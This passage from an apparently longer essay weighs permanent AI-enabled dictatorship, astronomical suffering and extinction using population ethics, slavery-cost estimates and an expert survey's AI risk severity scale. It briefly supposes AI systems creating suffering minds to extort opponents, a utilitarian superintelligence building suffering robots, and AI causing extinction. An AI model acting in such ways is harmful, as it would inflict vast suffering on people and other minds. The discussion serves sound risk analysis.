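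*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a state can't frighten an AI agent into obeying or inspire its loyalty, and because automation would leave more citizens redundant and angry. This is a good objection if the regime can't control its AI. If it can, it needs neither fear nor loyalty, and people without jobs can't pressure it by striking. History provides good evidence that regimes that depend on people's cooperation can fall, but much weaker evidence about a regime that doesn't need it.

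### How long would it last?

If a regime has the same chance, h, of collapsing each year, its expected length is 1/h years, so a 1% chance gives 100 years and a 0.01% chance gives 10,000. The table shows how this affects the comparison with extinction. As before, w is the unknown weight for a year under the regime, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a loss equal to death.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Expected length | Years of life under the regime | w at which it is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today |
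|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 800 billion | 0.4 |
| 0.33% | 300 years | 2,400 billion | 0.133 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 8,000 billion | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 80,000 billion | 0.004 |

In the last column, future people count as victims of the regime but not of extinction. In the top row, life under the regime would have to be almost as bad as migraine for the two catastrophes to be equally bad. In the bottom row, a loss smaller than that from mild anaemia would be enough.

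Nobody can measure h for a kind of regime that has never existed. The four regimes above have ruled for about 168 years in total, with three collapses, which suggests a yearly chance of collapse of about 1.8% and an expected length of 56 years. But none of them had advanced AI. Even a century of stability under a new regime would hardly show whether to expect it to last 1,000 years or 10,000. The regime would have a 90% chance of surviving that century if its yearly chance of collapse were 0.1%, and a 99% chance if it were 0.01%.

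A small doubt about h can also account for most of the expected length. Suppose someone is 99% sure that h is 1% but sees a 1% chance that it is only 0.001%. Their expected length is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099 years, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility they gave a 1% chance.

The chance of collapse may also fall over time. Forethought describes leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of collapse were 10% in the first decade and halved in every later one, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never collapsing. Its expected length would be infinite, unless something outside the model, such as the death of the sun, ended it.

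Estimates of the probability of such a regime are just as rough. Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

### A comfortable dictatorship

Imagine the regime treats its subjects well. They are healthy and prosperous, and they choose their own jobs, friends and hobbies. The ruler almost never interferes with them, but they have no say in how he governs and no way to remove him.

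Such a regime is less far-fetched than the history of dictatorship suggests. According to Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants. With advanced technology, a ruler might instead design people and digital minds to approve of the regime from the start, and Forethought considers this more likely than a population that secretly hates its rulers. In the same essay, Forethought warns that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. The comfortable version is therefore not a forecast, but it is useful because people who agree that a cruel dictatorship is terrible may disagree completely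 about a comfortable one.

If oppression is bad because it lowers well-being, the harm may be slight, and people living under the regime would probably report high life satisfaction in a survey. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that such reports can mislead, because people with little hope of a better life learn to want less. Philosophers call these reduced wants adaptive preferences. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

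Nussbaum's solution is to judge lives by what people can do and be, including whether they can take part in politics, rather than by how satisfied they are. By that standard the comfortable dictatorship fails, however happy its subjects are. Critics find this paternalistic because it overrules people's own view of their lives. One compromise is to trust the preferences of people who have lived both with and without political freedom. But after a few generations no such people would be left, and subjects designed to approve of the regime would do so whatever they had experienced.

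The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom in a way that doesn't depend on how people feel. In his account, someone is dominated if another person has the unchecked power to interfere in their life, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. By the same definition, a permanent dictatorship dominates all its subjects even if they live comfortably, and they can do nothing about it.

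A sceptic could ask what the subjects lose if the ruler never uses this power. One answer is that a later ruler might use it, but this only makes domination a risk to future well-being. Pettit holds that living at someone else's mercy is bad in itself. That seems right to many people, but it doesn't settle how to weigh domination against deaths. Someone can be certain that domination is a grave wrong and still not know whether 300 years of it is worse than 8 billion deaths. People who object that the regime violates political rights have the same difficulty, because a theory of rights mainly covers what rulers must not do, not how to add up the violations.

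On a third account, oppression is bad because of what humanity could otherwise have achieved. Forethought points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. If a permanent regime preserves its ruler's mistakes, such as mistakes about how to treat animals or digital minds, the future could be far worse than it might have been, even if every subject is content. The loss could be nearly as great as the loss from extinction, but it could also be small if free people would have made the same mistakes or if the regime eventually fell.

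### What the Home Office counted as the harm of slavery

Governments have occasionally tried to put a price on a loss of freedom. Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, estimated the cost of forced labour, sexual exploitation and domestic servitude for the UK Home Office. They calculated the physical and emotional harm to each victim like this:

cost = likelihood of an injury × share of health it takes away × how long it lasts × value of a healthy year

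The researchers valued a healthy year at about £70,000. They had no survey of victims, so they asked 17 support workers and four police officers how often victims were assaulted or raped in a typical case. They took the injuries that usually follow such crimes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers ordinary households, and the health lost to each injury from the Global Burden of Disease weights. For example, they estimated that a typical victim of sexual exploitation suffers 117 minor bruises in nine months. Each bruise takes away 2.6% of the victim's health for ten and a half days. Together the bruises take away 8.7% of a healthy year, which is worth about £6,000.

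The average cost of slavery was £328,720 per victim, of which £271,190 was for physical and emotional harm. The Home Office put the cost of a homicide at £3.2 million, so one killing counted as much as about ten cases of slavery. Most of the harm came from fear, depression and other emotional problems, which the interviewees thought nearly every victim suffered.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture the effects of slavery on "freedom, autonomy and relationships". The closest they come is putting a price on lost time. They value each hour that a victim would not have spent working at £5.54, a figure transport planners use for travel time. A captive who was never hurt, frightened or depressed would therefore add little to the total except about £133 a day in lost time. The comfortable dictatorship would not add even that, because people there keep their jobs and their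 free time.

The estimate is also a poor guide to how the harm grows with time. Domestic servitude typically lasted 24 months and labour exploitation nine, yet the physical and emotional harm was only about 5% greater for domestic servitude. The two crimes differ in other ways, but dividing these costs by the length of captivity and using the result as w would be a mistake. The figures are better evidence of how much injury and distress usually accompany slavery, and a cruel regime would also cause a lot of both.

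### Is a better future worth as much as survival?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be about as important as making sure that it survives. Preventing a small group from taking over the world is one of his suggestions for doing so. The argument uses a simple model from MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*:

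expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly achieve. A dictatorship that destroyed nearly all value would count as a failure to survive, while one in which people lived comfortably would reduce Flourishing.

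MacAskill's first premise is that Flourishing has more room for improvement than Surviving. He suggests that Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. At 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of the best future. Raising Flourishing to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

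Most of the argument depends on the 10% figure. If Flourishing were 90%, removing all risk to survival would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. Moorhouse and MacAskill, whose essay defends the low figure, measure value by gambles. If a future is worth 10% of the best one, an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than getting the lesser future for certain. Many people would find this absurd if the certain future were free of war, poverty and disease, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They argue that one unnoticed mistake could ruin a future that seems wonderful, just as slavery seemed normal to many past societies. If value depends on multiplying five factors, a future that scores 80% on each is worth only 33% of the best. This is a good reason to doubt that a pleasant future is close to the best one, but it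 doesn't show that the right figure is 10%.

His second premise is that fewer people work on Flourishing, because nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. This argument is less convincing for oppression than for, say, the fair division of distant galaxies, since people also have selfish reasons to avoid living under a dictator. Still, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked entirely on stable totalitarianism.

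The argument also depends on improvements lasting. Critics say that their effects will fade over thousands of years, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that history has been changeable because rulers die, rivals compete and new technologies upset the existing order, and that AI could end all of this. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. His reply works only if lock-in is possible, so anyone who thinks all dictatorships eventually fall has less reason to accept it.

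Finally, people must be able to do something about the problem. MacAskill thinks doubts about this are the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that work on Flourishing and work on survival have similar priority. Even if Flourishing is 36 times as big a problem as survival, survival comes first if an extra dollar solves more than 36 times as large a share of the survival problem.

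### When oppression would be worse than extinction

80,000 Hours says that stable totalitarianism could be "as bad (or even worse) than extinction". Whether that is true depends partly on the chance of recovery. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let q be the value of a future spent entirely under the regime. Suppose the regime has a probability p of being permanent, and otherwise falls early enough for humanity to lose almost none of its future. Then:

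expected loss from the regime = p × (1 − q)

If the regime has an even chance of being permanent and would then halve the value of the future, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the loss from extinction. A policy that made extinction one percentage point less likely would be worth up to four extra percentage points of risk of such a regime. The regime can be worse than extinction only if q, the value of the future under a permanent regime as a fraction of its value otherwise, is negative, meaning that such a future would be worse than no future. With an even chance of permanence, q would have to be below −1, and with a 10% chance, below −9.

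A regime that tortured vast numbers of people could have a value that low. An ordinary dictatorship probably would not, since most people living under one today seem to think their lives are worth living. A good chance of recovery therefore makes extinction worse than most kinds of oppression, but a cruel enough regime could still be worse than extinction.

Extinction might not be the end of civilisation either. Forethought gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. It also gives about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. The loss from extinction would then fall from 1 to 0.25, the same as the loss from the regime in the example. These probabilities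 are guesses, as is the chance that a dictatorship would fall.

Under the formula, a regime that eventually falls also counts as almost harmless, because its few centuries are compared with the whole future. Over 300 years, about 30 billion people would live and die under the regime in the Oppression scenario, and freedom for later generations would not help them. Anyone who thinks domination is bad in itself has to count those lives in full, even if humanity then flourishes for a billion years.

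## How bad suffering on a vast scale is

People disagree about how much it matters if a contented subject of a dictatorship loses only freedom, but almost nobody doubts that severe pain is bad for whoever feels it. The dispute over the Suffering scenario is about how far good lives elsewhere could make up for the pain, and whether a world with enough pain in it would be worse than no world at all.

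Writers on the subject call the danger a suffering risk, or s-risk, and define it in two ways. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Sotala and Gloor, instead defines them as involving severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann used the first definition in *S-risk FAQ* (2017) but had switched to the second by 2022.

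The Suffering scenario might not meet either definition, although its 300 billion years of severe pain are a lot by human standards. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. If many farmed animals suffer severely, the scenario's billion victims at a time would not be far beyond what already happens.

S-risks concern how much suffering the future contains, whether or not humanity survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones, which is an s-risk even though humanity has lost almost none of its potential. An s-risk could also follow extinction if the AI systems that killed everyone then created minds that suffer. S-risks also differ from oppression, since a dictator can keep people comfortable and a free country could vote to let companies mistreat digital minds.

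AI could lead to suffering on this scale in three main ways. Powerful AI systems in conflict could create suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort concessions from an opponent who cares about suffering. Cruel people in power could torture their enemies indefinitely, or fill games with sentient characters who exist only to be hurt. Companies or indifferent AI systems could run vast numbers of digital workers that feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to guide their behaviour.

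### Equal weight or extra weight

Classical utilitarians give suffering and happiness equal weight. For them, 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 equally happy lives are good. One simple argument for this view is that if someone would gladly accept an hour of unhappiness for slightly more than an hour of equally intense happiness, it seems arbitrary for anyone else to say the exchange left them worse off.

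The main objection to giving happiness and suffering equal weight is that enough happiness could then justify any amount of torture. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligent AI with classical utilitarian goals that tries to settle space quickly, because every delay reduces the number of happy lives that could exist. It might build robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer.

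Many people therefore give suffering extra weight. One reason they give is that the worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures. Sotala and Gloor also cite research showing that people on average never fully recover from disability or widowhood, while the boost from getting married fades almost completely. But intensity is a matter of fact, and a classical utilitarian can accept that torture is far more intense than any joy and still give suffering no extra weight beyond its intensity. The difference in intensity may also not hold for digital minds, if engineers could design them to feel pleasures as strong as their pains.

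A second reason, familiar from person-affecting views, is that absent happiness harms no one. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, finds nothing disastrous about a lifeless planet. Such a planet has no victims, whereas a planet full of torture does. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it faces the non-identity problem, which Clare's choice between two children illustrated.

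Knutsson's other argument is about consent. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly more risk, but not to do so to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks trying to create a vast, happy future resembles the second case. The people who would suffer if it went wrong can't consent, and they probably wouldn't be the people who would have been happy if it had gone well.

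Nobody can consent to being born, however, so this argument also counts against having children. It concerns which risks people may impose on others, so someone could accept it and still think that a world with a little torture and a great deal of happiness is better than an empty one.

### One tortured life against any number of good ones

The strongest way to give suffering extra weight is lexical priority, under which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, such as torture. People who hold this view can still think that more happiness is good.

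Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this view from claims that many people would accept, without endorsing it:

1. Enough tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. However many excellent lives are added to a world, adding enough lives just below that line as well makes the whole addition bad.
3. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, and the same would hold for any other number of tortured lives. That contradicts the first claim, and so would any figure in place of 1,000. A single tortured life is therefore worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
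4. Enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of excellent lives, and one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. One tortured life therefore outweighs any number of excellent lives.

The third step assumes that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Someone who believes in incommensurability can reject this assumption, but that makes little difference. Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion still follows without it, which is that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

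Rejecting one of the first two claims seems more promising. The first claim is a form of discontinuity, so it faces the spectrum argument about small steps from torture to headaches. The second is plausible for miserable lives but less so for lives that are only just not worth living, because some lives might be good enough to justify any number of these.

Supporters of lexical priority often appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child for other people's benefit, which can be wrong even if the city is good overall. In a variation, the child lives in a distant country and nobody benefits from her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy Omelas. Mogensen does not find it obvious that the city should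 then be sacrificed to save her.

### Would a painless end to all life be better?

Suppose someone could end all life instantly and painlessly. If only suffering counts, this would be the best possible outcome, because it would reduce future suffering to zero. Lexical priority seems to lead to the same result, because somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life in the future, and on this view no amount of happiness could make up for it. Many philosophers consider this implication a decisive objection.

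Mogensen describes two replies. The first is to reserve lexical priority for suffering so terrible that nobody can be confident it will ever happen. This works, but the resulting view would offer little guidance about most of the suffering people want to prevent. The second is that a theory about which outcomes are better does not determine what people should do. They may have strong independent reasons to preserve humanity, and duties not to kill.

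In practice, extinction would also involve suffering. Killing all humans would leave wild animals suffering, and an AI system that did it might create more suffering afterwards.

Defenders also argue for cooperation. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but advises against opposing people who hope for it and would rather work on making such a future go well. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly recommends compromise with people who want humanity to survive and flourish, because values differ and both groups achieve more by working together. Sotala and Gloor suggest looking for measures that reduce one risk without raising the other.

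These replies give good reasons not to destroy the world, but they don't deny that a painless end would leave things better. The case for cooperation also depends on some people rejecting lexical priority, since otherwise there would be nobody to compromise with. So a person who finds it unbelievable that an empty universe would be better than Omelas still has a reason to reject the view.

The objection is weaker against people who give suffering extra but limited weight. For them, whether an empty future would be better depends on how much suffering and happiness the future would otherwise contain.

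### The break-even exchange rate

Let r be the number of years of good life that one year of severe pain cancels. A future is worse than no future when:

r × years of severe pain > years of good life

Suppose 8 billion people live well throughout the 300 years of the Suffering scenario, and the 1 billion victims are extra beings, such as digital minds. The good lives add up to 2,400 billion years and the pain to 300 billion, so the break-even rate is 2,400 ÷ 300 = 8. If the victims were among the 8 billion, the rate would be 7, which matches the −7 in the earlier QALY calculation. What happens after the 300 years matters much more than this difference.

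| After the 300 years | Years of good life in total | Years of severe pain in total | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything ends | 2,400 billion | 300 billion | 8 |
| 1,000 more years of good life, without the pain | 10,400 billion | 300 billion | About 35 |
| A billion more years of good life, without the pain | 8 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^11 | About 27 million |
| A billion more years, with the pain continuing | 8 × 10^18 | 10^18 | 8 |

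With a rate of 10, the scenario is worse than no future if the world ends after 300 years or the pain never stops, but much better than no future if humanity recovers. Someone who accepts lexical priority would prefer no future in every row if severe pain is above their threshold.

The same rates show when the Suffering scenario is worse than extinction, provided that extinction would destroy the good years in the table. If only people alive today count as victims of extinction, the Suffering scenario is worse when r is above 320 ÷ 300, or about 1.07.

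The rate combines a fact with a value judgement. If severe pain is four times as intense as ordinary good life, and someone gives each unit of suffering twice the weight of a unit of happiness, r is 4 × 2 = 8. A classical utilitarian, who weights the two equally, would also get 8 if they thought the pain was eight times as intense, so two people can agree on the rate while disagreeing about ethics.

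In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus applies this reasoning to the whole future by comparing a person's exchange rate with the ratio of good to bad that they expect. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 who expects 1,000 times as much good as bad should favour preventing extinction. If they expect only 50 times as much good as bad, they should favour preventing suffering or improving the future in other ways.

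The expected ratio is as uncertain as the exchange rate. Some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, privately put it at a million to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is far too high, partly because technology has so far made life worse for farmed animals. Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful view, that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will abandon cruel practices once kinder ones are cheaper.

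### What people say when asked for a rate

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans what percentage of a world's people would have to be happy for that world to be better than no world at all. In the first study, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one.

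The second study used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with mild feelings at −1 and +1. Participants in the third study were told that mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average percentage who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
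| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild, equally intense | Mild, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

The last row suggests that people give suffering some extra weight even when intensity is equal, although 37% of participants in that study thought a share of 50% or 51% was enough. In the Suffering scenario, 8 of every 9 beings (89%) live well, so its world would be better than no world at all by any of these averages. But the answers varied a lot, so some participants would disagree.

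The averages are poor exchange rates because participants evidently did not use the scale as a measure of quantity. On such a scale, one person at −100 would cancel out 100 people at +1, but the average answer was 4.5. One person at +100 would make up for nearly 100 people at −1, but participants wanted more blissful people than mildly unhappy ones.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from this research to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world. Given how participants used the scale, this is weak evidence that the world is worse than nothing. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes more modestly from the same research that most people's views favour preventing futures with many miserable beings.

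Caviola and colleagues asked participants about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. Participants gave suffering no extra weight, judging that adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad. This is evidence against the idea that most people see no value in creating happy lives.

People are far less willing to accept pain in exchange for pleasure when they have to cause or feel the pain themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and when asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their mind, nobody gave a number below 800. In another version, the pleasure went to ten people for a minute each, and all but one participant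 said no number of people would be enough.

In 2015 Tomasik asked about 100 people how many extra years of happy, youthful life they would want from a genie in return for being burned in flames for one minute. Almost half would not accept any number, according to Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*. Someone who accepted 15 years would be trading one minute of burning for about 8 million minutes of good life. Tomasik points out that some may have distrusted the genie or assumed their burns would never heal.

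These results imply rates from below 2 to infinity, on both sides of the break-even rate of 8. Burning alive is much worse than most severe pain, which explains some of the range. The questions also differ, since someone can think a world is good overall and still refuse to torture a person to create it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* also notes that people may judge torture differently at a computer at home than they would while being tortured.

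### Animals and digital minds

These rates are all for human pain, but the victims in the Suffering scenario may not be human. To compare species, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates the size of an animal's welfare range relative to a human's. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst an individual can feel at any one time. The researchers list traits that may indicate a capacity for pleasure and pain, look for evidence of each trait in each species, and combine the results in several ways. They then adjust for the probability that the species is sentient, meaning it can feel anything at all.

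Suppose a species has an 80% chance of being sentient and would have a welfare range of 0.3 if it were. Its adjusted range is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so about four of these animals at their worst would count as much as one human at their worst. The figure depends on which traits the researchers choose and how they combine them, and nobody can check it by directly measuring how an animal feels.

Asking the public does not produce a more reliable number. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* compares two surveys about how many animals are worth as much as one human. The median answer for chickens was 500 in a survey of 50 blog readers and 25 in a survey of 263 online workers. For lobsters, the medians were 4,000 and 60.

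Applying the method to AI systems is harder still. One sign of pain in animals is that they trade it off against other goods, for example by putting up with extreme temperatures to get better food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) adapts this test to language models, so that researchers don't have to rely on the models' self-reports. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of people avoiding pain, so a model could make sensible trade-offs by imitating those people without feeling anything. The same problem affects most behavioural traits on a list designed for animals.

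An AI system may also lack a trait, such as a body that can be injured, for reasons unrelated to whether it can suffer. And humans may not be a useful benchmark. Knutsson warns that future beings could have a greater capacity for suffering than any that exist today, which would put their welfare range above 1.

### A small chance of very many victims

Even a low probability that AI systems can suffer could dominate the comparison if there are enough of them. Suppose companies run 10 trillion AI systems at any time, in conditions that would cause severe pain if the systems were sentient. Someone gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance and assumes a welfare range a tenth as large as a human's. The expected harm is then:

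10 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 billion humans in severe pain at any time

This is the same as the Suffering scenario. If a single star could power 10^25 minds, as Bostrom thought, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of their suffering would produce an expected harm 1,000 times as large.

Some people reject this reasoning because the probabilities rest on so little evidence. Nobody has grounds for choosing one in a trillion over one in a billion billion, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of a million. A funder who always prioritized the risk with the highest probability times number of victims could also end up letting whoever imagined the most victims set their priorities.

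Another worry is that the 10 trillion systems are built in the same way, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. In the example, a funder who protected them would therefore have a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing. It seems more reasonable to trust a small probability only as far as the evidence supports it than to ignore every probability below some cut-off. If people ignored every risk below one in a million, they could ignore a serious danger by dividing it into enough small ones. A cut-off could also rule out work on extinction, which usually relies on small changes in probability too, although the evidence for those is stronger than the evidence for the suffering of AI systems.

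Digital minds could also be happy, so a larger number of them could mean more good as well as more harm. Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this, but argues that anyone who gives suffering extra weight should still expect more harm than good from systems that nobody designed with welfare in mind. Suppose that, if the 10 trillion systems were sentient, half would be in severe pain and half would be living well. With an exchange rate of 1, the two halves cancel out at any scale. With a rate of 3, the pain outweighs the good lives three to one, and adding more systems in the same proportions makes the expected total worse.

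## Severity scales and legal thresholds for AI harm

Few people could say how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy, but anyone who writes a severity scale has to put both on it. Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have already written scales and thresholds for harms from AI, and these imply exchange rates between harms that a reader can work out by division.

### A survey of 272 experts

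In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

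The researchers defined five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They described each level for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to human rights, democracy and privacy. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones.

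To get a mean severity, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5, multiplied each number by its probability and added up the results. These five risks had the highest means under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
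| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean for each risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. No risk's chance of catastrophe fell below 5%, and five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

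These percentages are easy to misread, because an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used higher thresholds, in one case 800 million deaths, and yielded estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that their experts were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

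### What counts as catastrophic

The table gives part of the scale that the experts used.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
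| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

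Level 5 has no upper limit, so extinction gets the same grade as an event that kills just over a million people, a loss 8,000 times smaller. A loss of $100 billion also gets this grade, though it is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

The Extinction and Oppression scenarios both belong in level 5, as does the Diffuse-harm scenario if the harm is a loss of privacy. The scale therefore rates these very different catastrophes as equally severe. Bostrom's grade of "crushing" had a similar fault, because it covered both death and a ruined life. The Suffering scenario has no clear place on the scale, because none of the ten kinds of harm covers pain in digital minds or animals.

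### How many dollars equal a death?

Dividing the money at the edge of a level by the deaths at the same edge gives an exchange rate:

- At the top of level 3, $100 million ÷ 99 casualties is about $1 million each.
- At the top of level 4, $10 billion ÷ 1 million deaths is $10,000 each.
- At the bottom of level 5, $100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths is $100,000 each.

The rate falls from the bottom of level 4 to the top because the money grows a hundredfold while the deaths grow ten-thousandfold. All three rates are far below the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, the deaths at the top of level 4 would be worth $10 trillion, a thousand times the loss listed beside them.

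The gap between levels 4 and 5 comes from a late correction. The researchers first set the start of level 5 at $10 billion, but six experts who tried out the survey said this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion but left level 4 unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

Probably none of the experts believed that a death is as bad as losing $10,000. They probably pictured one kind of harm for each risk and ignored the other columns, which would make their answers hard to compare. Someone rating inequality and unemployment may have been thinking of financial losses, while someone rating weapons may have been thinking of deaths, so a 12% chance of catastrophe could mean something quite different for the two risks.

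### The trouble with averaging levels

The five levels form an ordinal scale, but taking their mean assumes equal steps between them. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people (level 3), while another has an even chance of harming nobody (level 1) or killing two million (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected number of deaths is 50 for the first and one million for the second.

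In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie at 3.49, although experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. They tie because experts expected slightly worse results from competitive dynamics in the cases that stop short of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a severe harm should not treat the two risks as equal.

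Changing the numbers assigned to the levels can change the order of the risks. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 put the levels in the same order as 1 to 5, but with them each risk's mean would rise by five times its chance of catastrophe. Power centralisation would then score 4.37 and overtake competitive dynamics, at 4.32. The uncertainty intervals for the two risks overlap so much that neither order is well supported, but the order should not depend on the choice of labels.

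One way to avoid this is to use only the order of severity levels. Vei and colleagues argue for this in their framework because precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that curators of an incident database rated the same incident differently. Their measure shows how concentrated each type of harm is at particular severity levels, and they find the highest concentration in political and physical harms. However, they say that on purely ordinal data their measure is a linear transformation of an older index based on average ranks. Averaging ranks again treats the steps between them as equal.

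It is safer to report the chance of each severity level separately and let readers decide how much worse one level is than another. Saeri and colleagues report the chances of catastrophe and have published their data, so a funder who disagrees with the labels 1 to 5 can recalculate the ranking.

They also asked all the experts which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Relying too heavily on AI came eighth on this list but only twentieth by mean severity. The researchers suggest that some risks may have been more prominent in the experts' minds, or that the experts cared about things the scale left out.

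### Why the researchers used the scale anyway

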